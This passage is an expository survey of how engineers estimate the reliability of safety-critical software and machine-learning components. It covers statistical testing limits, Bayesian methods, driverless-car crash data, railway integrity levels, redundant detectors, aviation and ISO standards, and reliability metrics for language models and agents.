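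Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could do better by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. As programmers removed the first six faults from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

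Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less.

They also derive a simple rule for an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

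R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

Other evidence helps less than one might expect. If a company has used a development method nine times and always succeeded, another of their formulas implies that an observer with no other knowledge should give the tenth project a 10/11 chance of success, which is far too low for a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people. Running several versions of a program and taking a vote would help enormously if their failures were independent, but experiments show a much smaller benefit. An input that makes one version fail is probably hard, so it is more likely to make the others fail too. Two pedestrian detectors trained on the same images would probably fail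 on many of the same inputs, since a person behind a parked van is hard for both to detect.

Both papers concern systems that act continually. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could measure very low failure probabilities for a slow system if they can run tests much faster than real demands arrive. If demands arrive once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes only 16 days. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

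Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on the debate and reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. The level of reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini still found that testing could not show that many requirements were met.

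### Using prior evidence conservatively

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, a driverless car may have driven millions of miles in simulation, and it may have a separate safety system that brings it to a stop and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and update it with the test results.

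When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior. People often choose a curve that is mathematically convenient, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1

- X is the unknown failure probability.
- ε is the engineering goal, which might be 100 or 1,000 times safer than the average human driver.
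- θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the system meets the goal.
- p_l is the lowest failure probability that current technology allows, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. If the test has no failures, this prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. Rearranging their result for this case gives the number of failure-free demands needed for confidence c:

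n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The next table applies the formula to a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, with 95 per cent confidence and a goal of one in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal (θ) | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the claim needs about as many demands as the classical test, which requires 30,000, although confidence has a different meaning in each method. If the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence, the number falls by almost three-quarters. At 95 per cent, no test is necessary because the prior confidence already meets the requirement.

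A single failure greatly increases the number of demands needed. If θ is 90 per cent and p_l is one in a billion, the number rises from 8,300 to about 123,000, well above the 47,000 of the classical method. Under the least favourable prior, any system meeting the goal is now as good as technology allows, and such a system would almost never have produced the failure that the testers saw. The lower limit p_l therefore has a large effect on the result, although it had none when there were no failures.

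The method is therefore only as good as the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues would base θ on how many earlier systems that passed similar checks proved as good as the checks suggested. Hardly any such history exists for a new type of learned component, so they look mainly to the conventional safety systems around it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

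### The record of one driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes enough data for outsiders to estimate how often its cars have serious crashes. By the end of March 2026, it had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 47 crashes. These figures imply that its cars were in about 3 such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers.

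With three failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate is about 7.75 divided by the distance, or 0.035 crashes per million miles. That is less than a sixth of the human rate of 0.23, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence is much weaker for some individual cities. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the upper limits are calculated by the same method as above.

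| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta. But human drivers would have had only about one serious crash over the same distance, so the absence of any is very little evidence of a lower crash rate.

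Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, and Waymo's figure combines the two. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, 220.6 million miles would support only a rate below one fatal crash in about 74 million miles. Zhao and colleagues give one in 10 billion miles as an example of a likely target. Showing that would take 30 billion miles without a fatal crash, about 136 times Waymo's total.

The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It doesn't correct the serious-injury rate for unreported human crashes, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin and for a broader class of crash. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed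 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes overall, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

Outsiders may be unable to calculate crashes per mile for other fleets, because American companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

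These rates also describe whole cars in particular places. They include crashes that were another driver's fault and exclude pedestrians the car failed to detect but did not harm, so they are not the failure probability of a learned component. Waymo says that none of the cities in its data has significant snow. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The sum over cells provides a way in principle, because an engineer can keep the failure probabilities and substitute a new profile, but someone must first measure the failure probability in snow.

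### Who decides whether an output is right

Every calculation so far assumes that testers can recognise a failure. In a test of 30,000 photographs, somebody has to supply the right answer for each one. Software testers call the difficulty of obtaining these answers the oracle problem.

Human labellers make mistakes, and at low failure rates their mistakes can outnumber the model's. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 photographs and the labellers once in 1,000, a test on 30,000 photographs will show about 3 real failures and 30 false ones caused by wrong labels. A panel of experts can tell them apart by reviewing every disagreement between model and label. The panel won't find the photographs that the model and the labeller both got wrong in the same way, because these are counted as successes. If the measured failure rate is one in 10,000 and another one in 10,000 photographs is missed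 this way, the true failure probability is twice the measured one.

A longer test does not solve this problem. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the labelling method misses a serious type of failure entirely, nobody should be more than 98 per cent confident in a claim that rests on the test alone, even after a billion demands. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that as simulated testing becomes cheaper, the main doubt shifts to whether the oracle and the test equipment are trustworthy.

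It is especially hard to tell whether a system acted correctly when its action changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the recordings that follow usually show whether that was safe. If it makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

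The records must also show what kind of failure occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", a cautious analyst might assume that all four were missed dangers. By the classical calculation, this would raise the upper limit on missed dangers from about 1.3 to 1.8 in 10,000. However, Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian assessments based on such coarse records can still be dangerously optimistic. Their model omits uncertainty about the right answers, so the problem may be worse in practice.

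### When the model changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim to be based on tests of the same software version that the claim is about. Developers often retrain learned components, which can change every parameter at once. Even a new random seed can produce a model that behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, as happened with the retina classifiers.

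Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives a new model every month. A month with no serious crashes supports an upper limit of 0.3 serious crashes per million miles for that version, which is higher than the human rate in Waymo's data. The fleet could have an excellent record for years without ever collecting enough evidence about the version currently on the road. Anyone who adds up the miles from all the versions is assuming that no update made the car much worse.

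The trend in failures across versions is not a safe basis for estimating the current version's probability of failure. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over, and recommended the models as an aid to planning tests. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against using the trend for safety claims. Littlewood and Strigini explain that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that a model of past improvement cannot predict that harm.

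Engineers can reuse some of the evidence from the old version if they have reason to believe that the update was an improvement. If they are 95 per cent sure that the old version met the target and 90 per cent sure that the new one is at least as good, they can be at least 85 per cent sure, before testing, that the new one meets it too. They need evidence for the 90 per cent figure, such as results from running both versions on the same recorded journeys. Zhao and colleagues develop a more careful version of this argument, using a joint prior for the failure rates before and after the change.

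Companies can also limit harm while they still have little evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a company releases a vehicle in stages. The company starts with a small fleet, so that few people are at risk if the prior confidence was misplaced, and each period of safe driving helps to justify a larger fleet.

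## Vital functions in railways and aviation

A railway needs approval before a new signalling system controls its first passenger train, whereas a taxi company can put a few driverless cars on the road and collect evidence as they drive. Railway engineers therefore have to argue in advance that dangerous failures will be rare enough. They have long experience of doing this for relays, circuits and ordinary software, but the same procedure suits learned components poorly.

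### Failing to the safe side

In railway signalling, a vital function is one whose failure can endanger people, such as setting the signals. Telling passengers when the next train is due is not a vital function.

Engineers design vital equipment so that its most likely failures stop the trains. In a traditional track circuit, a weak current runs through the rails of each section of line and holds a relay closed, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters the section, its axles short-circuit the rails, the relay drops open and the signal turns red. A cut wire or a flat battery also cuts off the relay's current and turns the signal red.

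Signal engineers call it a right-side failure when a fault makes a signal show red although the section is clear, and a wrong-side failure when the signal shows green with a train in the section. A line with frequent right-side failures is unreliable but can still be very safe. The numerical limits on vital functions apply to wrong-side failures.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

Engineers derive such a limit, called a tolerable hazard rate, from the accident they want to prevent. Suppose a railway will accept one harmful collision with an obstacle in 100 million hours of operation, and one undetected obstacle in ten leads to such a collision. The detection function may then miss an obstacle once in 10 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

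The European railway standard EN 50129 converts the rate into a safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

Engineers can calculate whether hardware that wears out or breaks at random meets the limit. They know from large numbers of similar relays or processors how often each part fails, and they combine these rates according to the design.

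Software fails because of dormant design faults, and testing can't show that these will cause a failure less than once in 100 million hours. The standards therefore don't require a calculated failure rate for software. EN 50128, the railway software standard that EN 50716 has now superseded, lists techniques such as formal specification, code review and coverage testing, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each integrity level. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, similarly sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more serious, and it states that reaching a given software level does not imply a failure rate.

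Engineers state the reliability of software in the most critical functions partly in qualitative terms. "SIL 4 software" means that a team used the methods prescribed for SIL 4, not that anyone has measured a rate of one failure in 100 million hours.

### Why prescribed methods fit learned components badly

The prescribed methods depend on a person being able to trace a requirement to the code that implements it. In conventional software, a reviewer can find the line that keeps a signal red while a train is in the section, but no line in a neural network defines an obstacle. Coverage testing has a similar problem. It is meant to ensure that the tests exercise every part of the program, but the program that runs a network does much the same multiplications for every image, so one photograph of an empty track may exercise nearly all of it.

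*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the AI committee of the engineering body SAE International, starts from the position that existing aviation standards can't be reliably used for AI. It lists the concerns that a new standard would have to address.

A new standard could prescribe methods for collecting data, labelling it and training the model, but following them would not determine the result as closely as following a method does in ordinary programming. The ten retina classifiers came from the same process but did not work equally well. An auditor who confirmed that the team had followed every step could not tell from this whether it was going to install one of the better ones.

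### Obstacle detection for a freight train

The alternative is to calculate a hazard rate for the learned component after all. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, attempt this for freight trains with no staff on board, running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open track. (Driverless metros have existed for decades, but on closed lines where unexpected obstacles are not a concern.)

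The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues take 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate, the upper limit of SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. A full bus on a level crossing would be an exception.

The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and a clear track only if both do. The voter signals a fault if the channels disagree for long.

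The calculation then goes as follows.

- Published results suggest that neither type of classifier currently misses fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles. The example assumes 4 per cent.
- If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- An obstacle or a degraded image is assumed to occur twice in 24 hours, so one module fails dangerously at a rate of (2/24) × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs.) This is about 1,300 times the tolerable rate.
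- The full system has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. If they are also independent, the hazard rate is (2/24) × 0.0016³, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour.

With redundancy, the result is nearly 300 times better than the target, even though each classifier misses one obstacle in 25. A single classifier could miss no more than one obstacle in 830,000 to meet the same target, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. A few hundred obstacles are enough to check a claimed miss rate of about 4 per cent.

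Gleirscher and colleagues find that faults in the sensors and voters hardly affect the total, partly because they assume that the supporting software has no design faults left. They set the probability of such faults to zero on the qualitative grounds that the software's developers must follow the methods for SIL 4.

They don't extend that assumption to the neural network, and they propose a test for types of obstacle that it can't recognise. The test is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to calculate how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. For ten equally common cards, the average is 29. In the test, the cards are classes of images that the network treats alike. Testers draw obstacle photographs at random until every known class has come up, then calculate how many more draws would probably reveal one further, unrecognised class. If none appears in those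 draws, they conclude that the set is complete. But an obstacle type that makes up one in a million photographs will probably not appear in 100,000 draws, whichever formula the testers use, and it can't appear at all if it isn't in the database.

### What the independence test can show

The result depends on six classifiers missing obstacles independently. Different cameras and power supplies make simultaneous hardware faults unlikely, but fog and snow affect every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on at least one channel detecting that its images have become useless, after which the train stops.

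One proposal for the classifiers themselves is a chi-squared test. A program works out which pixels each channel relied on to classify an image, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related across many images. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

A neural network and a conventional program can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle, so comparing the pixels they use does not show whether they fail together. A dark log at dusk, for example, may have too little texture for the network and too faint an outline for the conventional program. A direct test would count how often both miss the same obstacle.

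Failing to find a relationship in a sample also doesn't establish that there is none, and even a very weak one would put the hazard rate over the limit. The rate exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour if all six classifiers miss more than one obstacle in 830,000 for a shared reason. Since each classifier misses 4 per cent of obstacles, these shared misses would be only about one in 33,000 of its misses. If one miss in a hundred were common to all six, the hazard rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, more than 300 times the limit.

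EN 50129 also poses a regulatory obstacle because it accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, not against design faults or imperfect training. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore want to certify the detector under UL 4600, which lets them include the remaining errors of a trained model. But UL 4600 sets no numerical requirements for integrity levels, so they had to take the target of 10⁻⁷ from elsewhere.

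### The arithmetic of shared misses

A smaller example makes the effect easier to follow. Three detectors each miss 1 per cent of obstacles, and the system accepts whatever at least two of them report. It misses an obstacle when two or three detectors do. If p is the probability that one detector misses and the misses are independent, the system misses with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is 0.0298 per cent for p = 0.01. Voting has reduced the misses by a factor of more than 30.

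Suppose that all three detectors share a tenth of their misses. These shared misses affect 0.1 per cent of obstacles, and voting cannot correct them. The other misses, 0.9 per cent for each detector, are independent and add about 0.024 per cent by the same formula. The total is about 0.124 per cent, roughly four times the figure when all misses are independent.

The next table compares several voting rules. The last column applies if each detector also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear scenes, independently of the others.

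| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Misses, if independent | Misses, if a tenth are common | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least two of three | 0.030% | 0.124% | 0.030% |
| At least three of five | 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 2.97% |

If the detectors fail independently, going from three to five cuts the failure rate by a factor of 30, but if they share a few misses, it removes less than a fifth of the failures. The shared misses keep the rate from falling below 0.1 per cent however many detectors are added, so after the first three, an engineer would do better to spend the money on finding out why the detectors fail together.

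Software engineers have faced the problem of programs failing together since Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote on their outputs determines the result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that engineers cannot assume the programs fail independently, and how Knight and Leveson tested that assumption experimentally in 1986.

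The theory explains why keeping the teams apart isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. Two versions developed separately both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one obstacle in 50 is a dark shape at night that each detector has a 50 per cent chance of missing, and that every detector finds all the others. Each detector then misses 1 per cent of obstacles. Two detectors developed separately would both miss 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the 0.01 per cent that independence would imply.

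The specification can also cause shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites Bishop's work on ambiguities and omissions that lead several teams to the same fault. Training data is the equivalent for learned components. If the instructions for labelling photographs leave out people lying down, every model trained on those photographs is likely to have trouble recognising people in that position.

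### How much real models overlap

*On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) tests three classifiers that read handwritten digits, and a vote among them would have made more mistakes than the best one alone. The three were a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary as far as possible from the examples. Machida trained them all on the same 60,000 images and tested them on another 10,000.

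| | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 109 |
| Random forest | 293 |
| Support vector machine | 296 |
| All three at once | 66 |
| All three at once, if independent | 0.1 |
| Majority vote | 193 |
| Majority vote, if independent | 15 |

The other two models also made 66 of the neural network's 109 mistakes, or 61 per cent. All three failed together about 700 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

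The voting errors are the images that at least two models got wrong. On 20 images only the neural network was wrong, so the other two could correct it. But on 104 images only the neural network was right, and the two weaker models outvoted it. Machida derives a general condition from these two groups. A vote among three models beats the best model only if the best model alone is wrong more often than it alone is right.

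Three neural networks of different designs did better individually, with 89, 109 and 155 mistakes. All three were wrong together on only 29 images, but by the same formula, a vote among them would have made 90 mistakes, one more than the best network alone.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure of redundancy effectiveness. It is the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, with both improvements measured from the versions' average reliability. Machida's first three models have an average reliability of 97.67 per cent. Voting would raise this to 99.85 per cent if their failures were independent, but it reached only 98.07 per cent, which is about 18 per cent of the expected improvement.

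*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tests five object detectors with a simulated car, which is closer to detecting obstacles on a railway than recognising handwritten digits is. On average, all five detectors were wrong on 4.4 per cent of the objects in an image, counting both missed objects and false detections, while one detector alone was wrong on 19.4 per cent. Using several detectors therefore helped considerably, but all five still failed together far more often than the freight train calculation allows.

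Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on about 15.6 per cent of objects, whereas two with very different designs, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on only 7.1 per cent. Giving one detector five camera views, at most 1.2 metres apart, was less effective than giving one view to five detectors. The single detector still got 9.7 per cent of objects wrong in every view.

These figures are the best that any voting rule could achieve, because they count an object as covered if at least one detector gets it right. Actual votes did worse. The most accurate single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588. A majority vote of four detectors raised this to 0.609, but a majority vote of five scored 0.559.

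The freight train design is more diverse than most of these combinations, since half of its channels use no machine learning. That should reduce the overlap, but nothing in the measurements suggests a reduction to one miss in 33,000.

### Stopping on a warning

Machida concludes that using different models together is mainly useful for detecting errors. If two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the system can stop without knowing which. A monitor serves the same purpose when it independently checks a model's input or output.

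The halt turns an unsignalled failure into a signalled one, so safety improves but continuity suffers.

If a system answers only when all three digit classifiers agree, it will be wrong on at most 66 images, compared with 109 for the neural network alone. But it will also stop on 373 to 439 images, depending on how often the models agree on the same wrong answer, which is four to nine halts for each mistake avoided. In Machida's test on Belgian traffic signs, the three types of model disagreed on at least 15 of the 45 stop signs, so a car that halted at every disagreement would hardly be usable.

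The freight train loses reliability in the same way because it brakes if any of its six classifiers reports an obstacle. If each classifier raised a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and no two did so at the same time, the train would stop unnecessarily about once in 167 hours. The chance of completing a ten-hour journey without a false stop would be 94 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a single classifier. The hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ excludes these stops because they are right-side failures.

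A train can tolerate interruptions in its classifier's service because stopping puts it in a safe state. Its brakes work without the classifier, and other signals keep the following train away. But a train that slows at 0.5 m/s² needs more than a kilometre to stop from 120 km/h, so the warning has to come while the obstacle is still farther away than that.

An airliner can't stop in flight, so losing a function can be as dangerous as getting a wrong answer from it. Designers therefore need a fallback that keeps the aircraft flying. The usual target for catastrophic failures is no more than about one per billion flight hours.

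Suppose that a learned component gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of these. On both a train and an aircraft, one dangerous output in 100,000 hours gets through. When the monitor catches a dangerous output, the train stops, while the aircraft switches to its fallback. If the fallback fails to take over once in 10,000 attempts, this adds one dangerous failure in about 10 million hours for the aircraft. Both rates are far above the aviation target of one in a billion hours. To bring the first rate down to that target, the monitor could miss no more than one dangerous output in a million.

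A second neural network trained on the same images would be a poor choice for that monitor, so a different kind of information is better. For example, a program that finds the runway in a camera image could compare its result with the aircraft's satellite position and a map of the airport. If the two disagree and the warning comes early enough, the pilot can take over or climb away and try again. The pilot is then part of the vital function, and the Tempe crash showed how badly a person can perform as a fallback when there is usually nothing to do.

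Some faults allow the system to recover without stopping. In experiments by Machida (2025), random changes to a detector's parameters made a simulated car collide with other vehicles. A system of three detectors that voted could tolerate only one damaged model. When the system regularly replaced its models with clean copies, there were no collisions on any of the tested routes. Regular replacement protects continuity against corrupted memory or an attack, but not against weaknesses from training, because the clean copies have them too.

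### Current rules for learned components

Aviation regulators are extending the qualitative approach to cover data and training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

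In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain." The evidence EASA lists includes requirements, robustness testing, performance monitoring and controls on how developers collect and label data, with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It does not include a failure rate for the model. The restriction to a declared domain matters because a claim about daylight landings is much easier to support than one about landings in general.

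EASA also classifies systems by how much they do without a person. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the levels as assistance to humans, collaboration between humans and AI, and advanced automation. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, now in its second issue, offers guidance only for the first two levels, where a human is still involved.

Manufacturers are waiting for a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes it as development and assurance guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard was still a draft in August 2025, when the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists supporting information for the standard, with a target of June 2027, and a separate analysis of its gaps in covering reinforcement learning, in which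 a model learns by trial and error.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, calls for a safety argument that covers a model's wrong outputs as well as ordinary software and hardware faults. Developers can set numerical targets for the model as part of that argument, but the specification doesn't set one failure rate for them to meet.

The main cross-industry document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that describes risk factors and methods but imposes no requirements. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is meant to succeed it. Voting on the committee draft of the third part, which covers examples of application, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* page for that part.

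According to BSI, the British standards body, the new series keeps the scope of the old report, which covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. The last arrangement is the easiest to reconcile with a tolerable hazard rate. If a simple conventional device can stop the machine in time whatever the model does, engineers can calculate the device's hardware failure rate and develop its software by the prescribed methods. They then need a much weaker claim about the model, or possibly none. But the device has to recognise danger without machine learning, and a freight train needs a camera and a classifier because nothing simpler can identify every obstacle on the line.

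## Language models and agents

A language model's function changes with each request, because the user decides whether it should translate a letter, find a bug or plan a holiday, whereas the obstacle detector on a freight train has the same function on every journey. Service is correct when it does what it is meant to do, but with a language model the user supplies most of the intention, often in one vague sentence. If a tenant and a lawyer each ask for a summary of the same lease and receive the same page of plain English, the page may be correct service for the tenant and a failure for the lawyer, who needed the exceptions.

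It is also unclear whether to count responses or tasks. If a model misunderstands a question but answers correctly after the user corrects it, an evaluator could record one failure in two responses or one task that took slightly too long.

### Combining different kinds of work

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without a failure. Each task may include several related prompts and is drawn independently from the operational profile. The researchers acknowledge that language models have no specification, so the result always depends on a stated rule for scoring success.

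Their method, HIP-LLM, divides the model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science in Python. If θᵢⱼ is the chance of success in subdomain j of domain i, then

- pᵢ = Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ for a domain
- p = Σᵢ Wᵢ pᵢ for the whole model
- R(n) = pⁿ for n tasks in a row

The weights Ω and W describe how often users ask for each kind of work. Subdomains within a domain share a prior, so good results on one coding test raise the estimate for another. This helps most when a subdomain has few tests of its own. The method treats separate domains as independent, so coding results don't affect the estimate for reading.

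HIP-LLM gives a range because assessors rarely know exactly which prior to use. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. With a prior Beta(α, β), the estimated chance of heads is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). If the assessor specifies only that α and β each lie between 1 and 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow for those priors. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors give a range of 0.300 to 0.302.

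Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on four public sets of tasks. These are the success rates for two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Kind of task | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python | 3% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Data science in Python | 12% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 41% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
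| School reading exams | 44% | 84.0% | 55.2% |
| Weighted average | | 81% | 68% |

The weights reflect the sizes of the four collections, and the paper does not claim that they represent real use. They strongly affect GPT-4o's results. If school exams rose from 10 to 90 per cent of the reading tasks, its success rate on reading would fall from about 87 to 59 per cent, while Sonnet's would fall from 89 to 85 per cent.

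Sonnet completes 81 per cent of tasks, so it has about a 12 per cent chance of completing ten in a row if each task is drawn from the combined work of all users. If instead 85 per cent of users only asked reading questions and the rest only wrote code, about 21 per cent of all users would get through ten tasks without a failure, but a programmer's chance of doing so would be less than one in a thousand.

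The paper's results need some caution. Its graphs rank GPT-4o second of the four models, but its success rates and weights would put GPT-4o last by more than ten percentage points. In a simulation where the true success rate was known, two of HIP-LLM's large-sample estimates lie outside their own 90 per cent intervals, so the published table must contain a mistake. With smaller samples, HIP-LLM was about as accurate as a simple model without domains, but it has the advantage of showing how much its estimates depend on prior beliefs.

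HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new chat. In a long conversation, one early misunderstanding can spoil every later answer, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that such conversations need a different reliability model.

### Repeating the same task

In a separate experiment, a Python task counted as a success if any of Sonnet's three attempts worked. The success rate rose only from 47.1 to 49.4 per cent. If the attempts had failed independently, it would have reached 85 per cent. Sonnet evidently failed on mostly the same tasks each time.

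Researchers call this measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test three versions and keep the one that works. It does not suit a customer-service agent that issues refunds, because nobody can try a refund three times and keep the best one. (An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a database, so that it can carry out a task in many steps.) In 2024, the creators of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, therefore used pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed:

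pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ

Here pₜ is the chance of success on task t. Suppose two agents handle five equally common types of request. Agent A always succeeds on four types and never on the fifth. Agent B succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each type.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in eight attempts at the same task (pass@8) | 80% | Over 99.99% |
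| Eight successes in eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) | 80% | 17% |
| Eight successes on eight tasks drawn at random | 17% | 17% |

The last row gives reliability as HIP-LLM defines it, which is the same for both agents. A user with requests of every type gains nothing from agent A's consistency. But the company running the service can gain a lot, because it can send the fifth type of request to a person and have perfect service on the rest. With agent B, the company would have to check every result, but retrying a failed request usually works.

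### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

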